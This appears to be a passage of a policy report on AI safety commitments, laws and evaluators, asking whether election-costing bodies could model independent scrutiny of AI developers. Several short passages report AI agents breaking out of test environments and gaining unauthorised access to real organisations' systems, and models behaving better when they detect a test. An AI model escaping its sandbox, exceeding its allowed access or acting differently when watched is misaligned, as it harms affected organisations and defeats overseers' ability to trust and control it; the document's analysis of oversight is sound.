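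A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised safeguards, not that the company left its weights unguarded. Companies have some reason to keep quiet about their security. The scores therefore show how much companies reveal about keeping their promises, which may differ a lot from how well they keep them. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the scheme. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no system to monitor the companies or inform the public.

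The next set of commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, was more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more joined later. Each company had to state in its framework what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't, it would not develop or deploy the model. The promise on outside scrutiny was much weaker, because companies agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks.

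Twelve of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025, some of them late. Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft in February 2025 and the final version in August. Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French research group, scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The scores cover only the written frameworks, so a company with a good framework could still ignore it.

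A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish that a company has broken such a promise. Google made the model available in March 2025 and published the document describing its safety tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Time magazine reported that Britain's government testers had received the model only after the public did. Google called the March version experimental and said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the job of deciding who was right.

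### The EU code: signed, half-signed and refused

The European Union's AI Act imposes safety, transparency and copyright duties on developers of general-purpose models. One way to meet them is to follow a voluntary code, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies get less paperwork and more legal certainty in return for signing than if they prove compliance in some other way.

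The Commission lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (Reuters, 2025) reported that companies that decline to sign lose the legal certainty that signing provides.

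Meta refused outright to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The first complaint is odd, since legal certainty is the code's main benefit. The second has some merit, because the Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, while the code also expects qualified outsiders to do some of the testing. The code makes exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that search for an evaluator and can't find one.

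Meta's refusal to sign the code did not exempt it from the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company outside the code must demonstrate compliance by other means, which probably explains why so many companies signed.

### Two declarations in the autumn of 2026

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists the signatories as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and adds that the audits are to be internal and external. The White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026) described part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution"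 crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies as signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. More could still join. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, without the Japanese firm Sakana AI. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

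The declaration sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that it was too weak. Its wording on outside testing is also inconsistent. One passage commits all signatories to meet national safety standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". Another commits developers only to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently allows no outside evaluation could cite the reference to existing practices to keep refusing it.

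The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could become the most useful part of the agreement, because outsiders could compare companies. But the text has no rule on who decides what is sensitive. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" in its list of urgent priorities. The Canadian version of the list omits the word, and neither version creates a body to carry out verification.

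| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Call, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |

A "no" may mean that a company was not invited rather than that it refused, and some Dutch parties without a costing were not invited either. Still, Meta signed both American documents and neither of the European ones, although it had accepted the Seoul commitments. Its decisions seem to depend on who is asking and on what terms.

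### What government testers see

Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so their access depends on agreements like the ones OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American body in August 2024, which promised it access to major new models before and after release.

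The two institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, and published reports under their own names. They warned that their time had been limited and their findings were preliminary. Testers have since had deeper access in some cases. OpenAI said in September 2025 that British testers had worked with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and with versions of its models that had some protections switched off. This is the company's own account. Testers need this kind of access to tell whether a model is harmless in itself or only because its safeguards are working.

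The institutes don't consistently publish what they find. Much of it goes to the developer so that it can fix the problem. The public often learns about a test only from a few lines in the system card, a document the company writes and publishes with a new model, and the company chooses what to include. There are good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. But an outsider can't tell whether a result was withheld for safety or because it was embarrassing.

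CAISI has more freedom when it doesn't need a developer's permission to test a model. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, so CAISI could test them by itself. In September 2025 it published a highly critical comparison of them with American models, which the US commerce secretary used to warn against relying on foreign AI. CAISI was independent of DeepSeek, but not of the US government, which wanted American companies to win.

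Compulsory tests would not necessarily give the testers much power. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The think tank concluded that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also questioned a plan to create a market of private assessors when there are only about five frontier companies to assess.

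### Private evaluators, as guests and as residents

Private groups such as METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, work under similar constraints. The developer decides whether to give them access, when, and to which version of the model. Evaluators usually sign a confidentiality agreement.

METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 was unusually open about the terms of access. Before release, OpenAI gave METR access to the model, including its written reasoning, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. Those answers helped METR judge whether it could trust its test results. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to review and approve the report before METR published it, a condition that METR said did not apply to its other reports. OpenAI could therefore have stopped publication, though it may not have changed anything important.

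A newer arrangement places evaluators inside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should slow down so that work on risks could keep up (Amodei, 2026). His plan included evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has since begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei adds there that the White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

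Unlike a tester who gets a finished model for two weeks, an embedded evaluator can watch staff make decisions and examine models the company never releases. But evaluators who work among a company's staff every day may come to share its views. The company can also end the arrangement as long as it is voluntary.

Amodei thinks competition for staff spreads such voluntary steps. When recruits join because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce and many care about safety, but it is a chief executive's account of his own company's good influence.

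### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes an index of AI companies' safety practices. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute's staff collected public evidence and sent each company a questionnaire. A panel of eight outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in every area, and the average became its overall grade.

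Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies were in the D range. Five of the eight companies answered the questionnaire, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not. A company that doesn't answer still gets a grade based on public information, so it may miss out on marks for good practices that nobody outside the company knows about.

The grades are partly a matter of judgement, and the institute that picks the panel and the indicators has strong views on what companies should do. A reader who thinks superhuman AI is a distant worry would weight the six areas differently, but can at least look at each one separately because the institute publishes the evidence behind the grades.

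Researchers at Stanford and other universities avoid some of this by assessing only disclosure. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 items it makes public. In 2025 the scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and the image company Midjourney. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, but the researchers had also changed the questions and added companies, so it is unclear how much of the fall reflects greater secrecy. A high score does not prove that a company is safe, because it could earn the points by fully describing a reckless test programme.

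### What the law now requires

| | In force | Main duties | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Test the most advanced models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Expected of companies that sign the safety chapter of the code, with exceptions |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Not required, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part |
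| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours | Not required |

Under the EU code, a developer of the most advanced models sends its full safety report to the Commission's AI Office, while the public gets at most a summary. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

California relies more on public disclosure. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, even if none were. An earlier draft of the law would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies subject to the stricter duties, since they have annual revenue above $500 million. New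 York's law allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

These laws make some of the earlier promises enforceable. A company that publishes a framework in California and then ignores it can now face a penalty, whereas breaking the Seoul commitments never carried one. But the state's penalties apply to what the company chose to write, so it risks less by writing a vague framework than a precise one.

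### Amodei's plan and the case against it

No American federal law requires outside testing of frontier models. Anthropic asked Congress for such a law in June 2026. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for qualified independent evaluators with enough funding and access, and for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. According to Quartz (2026), the proposal applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. The tests would have covered biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that speeds up its own development.

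On 30 November Amodei went further with a new five-part plan: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training as well as releases. Amodei wants a law because he thinks voluntary promises don't reach everyone: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

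David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only established companies can afford. He wrote that assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when they sell a single family of models. He argued that such checks would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build.

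The arithmetic behind this objection is sound. If an assessment cost $5 million (an invented figure), it would take 0.05 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and half the revenue of one earning $10 million. But Anthropic's June thresholds would have left out nearly every small company, so a law that kept them would largely answer Sacks. Anthropic also wanted an agency to review the criteria at least once a year, however, so a start-up could not be sure of staying exempt. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates worry about small models too, particularly ones that people can download and alter. An exemption for start-ups would leave those models unexamined.

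Others think the plan is too weak. Anthropic said it would start on its own with a 14-day wait, though it wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026) called this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and wants the race to more powerful AI stopped altogether. Anthropic could reply that a company waiting alone loses ground to rivals that don't wait, which is the main argument for a common rule. Congress had not passed such a rule by early December.

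## Which parts of election costing could work for AI developers

As long as no law makes every frontier developer accept outside testing, the Dutch precedent is attractive, because most Dutch parties accepted scrutiny for decades without one. Nobody seems to have published a full argument for copying it, but the Dutch and Australian experience suggests one with four steps:

1. Frontier developers need people to trust them, and their own assurances cannot earn that trust.
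2. An independent monitor could supply it by examining developers' plans and conduct and publishing the findings.
3. Once most developers take part, the people they depend on will suspect those that refuse.
4. Scrutiny therefore spreads to nearly every developer without a law.

One British proposal cites a budget watchdog as its model, but the new body would examine the government's preparations rather than AI developers. *Government in the Age of Superintelligence* (De Minckwitz, 2025), a report for the think tank Policy Exchange, argues that Britain's political and bureaucratic structures do not suit the speed of technological change. According to City AM's *Government urged to add AI minister to every department*, the report calls for an Office for Superintelligence that works like the OBR. It would advise public bodies and audit how well the government has prepared.

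*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes something closer to election costing. Each developer would publicly answer three questions: who inside the company can stop a training run or a release, who outside it checks that decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. A small independent body would judge whether each answer names a person, a date and a number, and whether anyone has used or tested the power to stop. It would also keep a public register of who had answered. The paper's precedents are a Swedish council of judges that comments on draft laws and the yearly public test of British coins. Three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

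### The argument against the record

Some customers need more than a developer's word, such as hospitals that answer to patients for using AI in diagnosis and banks that answer to regulators. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that such organisations can adopt AI only as fast as they can defend the decisions it affects, so a developer with credible outside checks would sell to them first. They give no sales figures, and they concede that a developer gains nothing by being the first to adopt such checks if buyers don't ask for them. The lack of them has not held back spending so far. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic agreed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, when no developer had said who outside the company could stop anything.

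A new monitor may not be able to supply the missing trust. The CPB had existed for 40 years before it first costed party platforms. When Britain's OBR was four years old, ministers said it was too young to cost manifestos. An existing body such as the AI Security Institute would have an advantage, but it is part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of the British government. This need not disqualify it, since the CPB also belongs to a ministry, but it would need something like the Dutch rules that forbid ministers to interfere with methods and findings.

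Refusing to take part must also do a party or developer more harm than taking part, and in the Netherlands it often doesn't. DutchNews.nl reported that during the 2025 campaign Eric van der Burg, a VVD member of parliament, had to admit that his party's plans would increase poverty, from 2.8 to 3.5 per cent of the population by 2030 according to the CPB. The PVV had no such figures to explain because its plans had not been costed. A developer that took part would run the same risk with every unflattering test result, which rivals, journalists and lawyers could all use against the company.

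The claim that scrutiny spreads by itself has the least support. Participation by Dutch parties took 24 years to peak and then fell, and the party that won the 2023 election had refused to take part. Australian parties can ask for a published costing during the campaign, but the PBO received no such requests in 2025. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a norm that takes two decades to develop would come far too late.

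### Seven parts, compared

Individual parts of election costing could still be useful even if the argument as a whole fails. The equivalents in the table are conjecture, since nobody has tried them together.

| Part | In election costing | For AI developers | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | A list of concrete measures | A list of concrete commitments, plus records of conduct | Yes, with the records added |
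| Baseline | The forecast if policy does not change | The developer's previous model and safeguards | Roughly |
| Method | The same economic models for every party | The same tests and definitions for every developer | Only for simple measures so far |
| Private drafts | Parties see results and revise their plans | Developers see findings and respond | Yes, without the right to withdraw |
| Publication date | Shortly before the election | A fixed date every six months | Yes, with extra reports for new models |
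| Invitation list | Parties with seats | Developers above a size threshold | Yes |
| Audience | Possible coalition partners | Buyers, lenders, insurers and staff | Uncertain |

The Dutch insistence on concrete measures would be valuable in scrutinising AI developers. A developer that promises "rigorous testing" would have to say which tests, who runs them and what result would delay a release. But a developer's conduct matters at least as much as its plans. Election costing examines only plans, and the CPB largely ignores whether ministries could carry them out.

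In 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of their test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, it found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A list of the company's commitments would not have revealed these cases.

A baseline is harder to define. "Unchanged policy" has a fairly clear meaning for a budget, because existing laws set tax rates and benefits, but a developer's next model will differ from its last one whatever the company decides about safety. The best substitute is probably the previous model with its safeguards, as they stood on a set date. The CPB similarly published its baseline in August 2023 and did not update it for the new measures in the cabinet's September budget.

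Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest another comparison between generations of models. Developers would publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a company builds each model in 70 days and the checkers need 100, they will fall behind. A company that starts on its second model straight away will have it ready a month before the first has been checked. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures don't measure the quality of the review, but they do show when checking has fallen behind.

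### A method that everyone accepts

Economists dispute the CPB's models, but the CPB applies the same models to every party and advises readers to compare parties rather than rely on the exact results. A monitor might similarly hope to rank AI developers without claiming to know the true level of risk.

Rankings can be reliable despite errors only if the errors affect everyone in much the same way. The errors that Knoben and colleagues simulated in a Dutch economic model mostly did, so the parties' ranking on unemployment hardly changed. Errors in AI tests can affect one developer's results but not another's, which could make the ranking wrong. Testers may not know how to get one model to perform at its best, while another may detect the test and behave better than usual.

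*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, considers the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a template. Separate research teams build their own models, and the panel combines the results into one assessment. But participants noted that the panel works by consensus, which lets governments press for cautious wording, and that its reports have tended to understate how fast the climate is changing. A similar panel for AI would face the same pressure, because frontier developers have strong commercial reasons to play down the risks of their systems. This favours the Dutch arrangement, in which the examiner listens to the parties but settles the findings alone.

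### Private drafts and public dates

Developers would probably like the private draft round because it lets them correct factual errors and fix problems before rivals hear about them. Rosenbacke and colleagues would show each organisation the judgement before publication and print its response, unchanged, beside it. The organisation could not block publication, whereas OpenAI could when METR tested GPT-5.

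In the Netherlands, the CPB does not reveal which parties are taking part, and parties may withdraw at any time. Both rules would have to be dropped for AI developers, because a developer could read a damning draft and withdraw without the public knowing. The monitor could prevent this by publishing the list of participants on the day sign-up closes.

Drafts also raise a problem that budget offices don't have, because a company may already be using a dangerous model internally while it argues about the draft. A badly designed tax does no harm until the party proposing it is in government. The monitor would need a faster procedure for urgent findings, agreed in advance.

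Developers have no election to make them all report on the same day. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a fixed deadline, with first judgements within eight weeks and updates every six months. A common date makes refusals easier to notice, because an empty entry appears next to rivals' full ones. A developer could still launch a new model the day after publication and go nearly six months without a review. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop wanted institutions to collect incident reports and usage data and use them to trigger new reviews. A major release could also trigger one.

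The invitation list is important and easy to copy. If the monitor publishes the names of every developer it invites, no developer can claim that it wasn't invited, as NSC truthfully could in 2023. Using a computing-power threshold to decide whom to invite would still miss some newcomers, and would do little about altered copies of publicly downloadable models, because often no company is responsible for those copies.

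### Who could play the coalition partner

Dutch parties that hope to govern need other parties, which understand what a missing costing means. AI developers also depend on several groups, but none is both as necessary to them and as able to understand what a missing assessment means.

Government buyers come closest, because they can write conditions into contracts and legislatures can attach conditions to the money. But governments want the most capable systems for their armed forces and intelligence services. An official who thinks a developer that refuses scrutiny has the best model may buy it anyway, much as the VVD needed seats after the 2023 election and so formed a coalition with parties that had no costing. A government also might not want a monitor to look at its own use of AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that existing checks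 on military, intelligence and police uses are weak. Developers can't make up for this, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data.

*The OBR*, a submission to a parliamentary inquiry (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions help to reduce governments' borrowing costs. Lenders have good reason to value outside scrutiny, because they lose money if a government can't repay and gain nothing extra if it does unexpectedly well. An AI company's shareholders, by contrast, may gain enormously if it gets ahead, so the banks and bondholders that finance data centres look like a better audience for a monitor.

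Insurers could also demand a report before they offer cover. They have the staff to understand it and would bear part of any loss. But the richest developers could do without insurance, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. Rosenbacke and colleagues add cloud providers to the list, because developers can't train models without computing power. But some of the largest cloud providers develop AI or have invested in a developer, so they would be judging rivals and partners.

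Developers have many business customers, and many of those can switch to a rival, so a developer that refuses scrutiny could lose sales. That threat may not be enough to make it take part. Suppose a developer has sales of $20 billion a year, a tenth of which come from customers who would rather not buy from a company that refuses. Refusing puts $2 billion at risk. If scrutiny delays two releases by a month each, at a cost of $0.8 billion a month, taking part costs $1.6 billion and the developer agrees. But if a third of those customers stay because no rival's model is good enough, only $1.3 billion is at risk, and the developer refuses. A company with a clear technical lead therefore loses least by refusing, and its models may also be the ones that most need examining.

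AI developers' staff understand the technology and are hard to replace. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Their other example, Evan Hubinger, stayed at the company and said publicly that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Researchers like these could refuse to work for a company that rejects scrutiny, although the company might then hire people who mind less.

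### One pledge, three tests

Australia's post-election report covers only promises that are public, specific and material (PBO, *Appendix E*, 2025), and this test is easy to adapt to AI. It could be applied, for example, to the commitment Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, made in September 2026 that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.

The pledge is clearly public. Amodei published it under his own name, and the PBO gives weight to who makes a statement. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, so his commitment would count too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work. The PBO would call that statement aspirational and leave it out.

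Anthropic's pledge specifies who gets access and for how long, but the word "employee" leaves the level of access unclear, because an engineer who trains models sees far more than someone in sales. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the plan with bank supervision, which Amodei had offered as a template, and find three things missing: pay that does not come from the company, a fixed procedure for escalating concerns, and a final authority in that procedure with the power to act.

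The Australian PBO's *Election commitments report overview* (2024) states that the office treats promises as ongoing unless the party publicly says otherwise. A monitor could fill gaps in safety pledges the same way, by assuming that a pledge starts at once, has no end date and covers all of a company's frontier models, including those it uses only internally, unless the company publicly states something narrower. The PBO can also question people outside a party who helped to develop a promise, and a monitor could similarly ask evaluators what they were able to see.

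Materiality needs a new definition, because AI safety has no equivalent of an effect on the budget. One option is to count a pledge if it changes what outsiders can learn or what the company may do. A pledge to give evaluators access would count because it lets outsiders learn more, even though evaluators can't stop the company from doing anything. That pledge is also new, whereas a promise to publish a safety framework would no longer count in California, where the law already requires large developers to publish one. The PBO likewise excludes promises that are already in the baseline.

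The monitor would list Anthropic's pledge and fill the gaps in it with assumptions. Anthropic later promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to develop the next one. That promise is more specific, and an evaluator with access to the company's records could check the dates.

Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (PBO) leaves out promises that depend on someone else's uncertain decision. That rule would work badly for AI developers, because it would exclude pledges such as "we will slow down if our rivals do". Developers say that none of them can slow down alone, which makes conditional pledges some of the most important they could offer. A monitor should list these pledges separately and require each company to state exactly what its rivals would have to do.

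### Measuring risk and human influence

Because budget figures have to add up, the budget balance is the same whether GroenLinks-PvdA's proposed tax credit counts as spending or as a tax cut. Measures of AI risk have no comparable total, so choosing different definitions can change the overall result.

The problem is worse for slow social changes. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that institutions serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions could drift away from human interests without any machine rebelling. The paper suggests measures that a monitor might track:

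- AI's share of economic output, separate from the shares of labour and capital;
- the fraction of major company decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much they spend without supervision;
- how much widely read or watched material people still create, and how common close relationships with AI systems are;
- how complex laws have become, and what role AI plays in courts, policymaking and security forces.

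Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems lack outside reference points. They also say it is an open question how to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence.

In a hypothetical company, managers approve 1,000 decisions a week. An AI system drafts 950 of them, and the managers usually approve those within ten seconds. People make all of the decisions if approving one counts as making it, but only 5 per cent if preparing it is what counts. A developer could choose whichever definition suited it without saying anything false.

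Some critics also doubt the underlying scenario. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises it and a similar account, and points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A monitor that made these indicators central to its reports would therefore take sides in an open dispute. Developers also hold little of the evidence. They could report what share of their own research decisions AI systems make, but national statistical offices would have to measure AI's share of the economy.

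The monitor could start with things that are easy to count, such as serious incidents, days spent on independent checks and releases that a company changed after someone objected. The CPB's first report on platforms was 16 typed pages, and it took decades to add climate and free time. Developers might attend to whatever the monitor counted and neglect the rest, as Dutch parties learned to write platforms that would score well. Changing some of the measures each year would limit this but weaken comparisons over time.

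If Kulveit and colleagues are right, developers may also come under less pressure to accept scrutiny voluntarily. A developer listens to its researchers because it can't do without them. As its own AI systems do more of the research, it will lose less when a researcher resigns in protest.

### Secrets and money

A budget office can estimate the cost of most election promises without the party's help. In 2023 one economist did this for Dutch parties that had refused to have their manifestos costed. Outsiders could not assess an unreleased AI model this way, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

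OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, according to the UN scientific panel that Rosenbacke and colleagues cite. An outsider who saw only what the company chose to share would probably have taken longer.

Trade secrets are an obstacle, but other fields have found ways around similar ones. Participants in the *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* workshop wanted a trusted third party that belonged to neither government nor industry. They pointed to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs because airlines hesitated to share safety data directly with their regulator. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a public summary showing that a decision record exists, who made the decision and whether anyone challenged it, while the supervisor keeps the evidence. A company that wanted to withhold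 part of the summary would have to give a reason and a time limit.

The CPB and the PBO are publicly funded, and an AI monitor would need income that developers can't cut off. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats separating who pays from who evaluates as a separate design question, alongside access to company information. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which concerns monitoring for loss of control over AI, says charitable funding has a drawback too, because the monitor may come to depend on a few wealthy people. It prefers contributions from many governments. It adds that a monitor that runs on developers' computers can't assess those developers.

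Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a levy on developers and large investors, with no contributor paying more than 20 per cent of the fund. That cap requires at least five contributors. If the only contributors were five developers paying equal shares and one left, the other four would each provide 25 per cent, which exceeds the cap. Investors would have to provide a substantial part of the fund, or any developer could endanger the monitor by leaving.

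### When one developer refuses

*Charted Choices* is still useful when five of fifteen parties don't take part, because voters can compare the other ten. A party that refuses can damage the public finances only if it governs, and then its coalition partners and parliament get another chance to examine its plans. A developer that refuses can release a dangerous model without needing anyone's votes.

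Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and scrutiny halves that chance for those that accept it (all these numbers are invented). Without scrutiny, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent

It falls to 5.9 per cent if four developers take part and to 4.9 per cent if all five do. One refusal makes little difference here because the developer that refuses is no more dangerous than the others.

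If the refuser's chance is instead 10 per cent, the total is 17.0 per cent without scrutiny, 13.5 per cent if only the four safer developers take part, and 8.7 per cent if all five do. Most of the benefit is therefore lost when the riskiest developer refuses. This second case seems more realistic, because the riskiest developer also has the strongest reason to refuse.

Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a voluntary contract binds only the developers who choose to sign it, and see it as a way to build expertise while legislators write a law. They cite as a precedent the New York clearing house, an association through which banks examined one another before the United States had a central bank. It suspended or expelled members that failed its examinations, and a statutory system later took over the task. The comparison makes voluntary AI scrutiny look stronger than it is, because an expelled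 bank lost a service it needed every day. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that any rule that could halt training or a release should take effect only once a set number of developers have signed, so that no developer has to stop alone.

### Three designs

| | Voluntary joint report | Legal duty with opt-in | Confidential advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest model | The CPB's *Charted Choices* | The PBO's Election Commitments Report | The PBO's private costings |
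| Who takes part | Invited developers that agree | The largest developers must, others may | Any developer that asks |
| What the public sees | Findings on all participants, on one day | Findings on every large developer | Only what the developer releases |
| Main weakness | The riskiest developer can refuse | It needs a law | Nobody outside notices a refusal |

Confidential advice would be the easiest part to arrange, and the AI Security Institute already gives some to companies whose models it tests. Such advice can catch faults early, but it puts no pressure on a developer that stays away. It could even weaken a public report, because developers who could choose between the two would probably choose private advice. Australian parties make heavy use of the PBO's private costings but asked for no published ones during the 2025 campaign. A monitor should therefore give confidential advice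 only to developers that have agreed to a published report.

A voluntary joint report could start without a law. Dutch costing began this way in 1986, when three parties asked a willing bureau to cost their manifestos, and three or four large developers could make the same request of an independent monitor. The report would give examiners experience and settle some definitions. The Dutch record gives no reason to expect that the remaining developers would follow, least of all one whose technology is ahead of the others'.

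Only the legal duty would bind a developer with something to hide, and American legislators have already drafted versions of it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers above a computing threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy before release or face steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes another bill under which CAISI would oversee independent verification organisations on a budget of $100 million a year.

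The effect of such a duty would depend on its details. Belgium requires parties to submit priorities for costing but lets them choose which ones, so the monitor would do better to compile its own list of each developer's commitments, as the PBO does. It should also publish before a model's release or on the same day. Australia's report comes after the vote, and although the Greens knew the report was coming, they released no total for their promises before the 2025 election, according to the PBO's *Major party election commitments*. Smaller developers could opt in, as the independent Helen Haines did in Australia, and use the findings to win customers who had never heard of them.

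A national law would still not cover developers abroad unless it applied to everyone who sells in that country, as the EU's AI Act does. Even then, a developer could stay out of the market, and people could download its models anyway.
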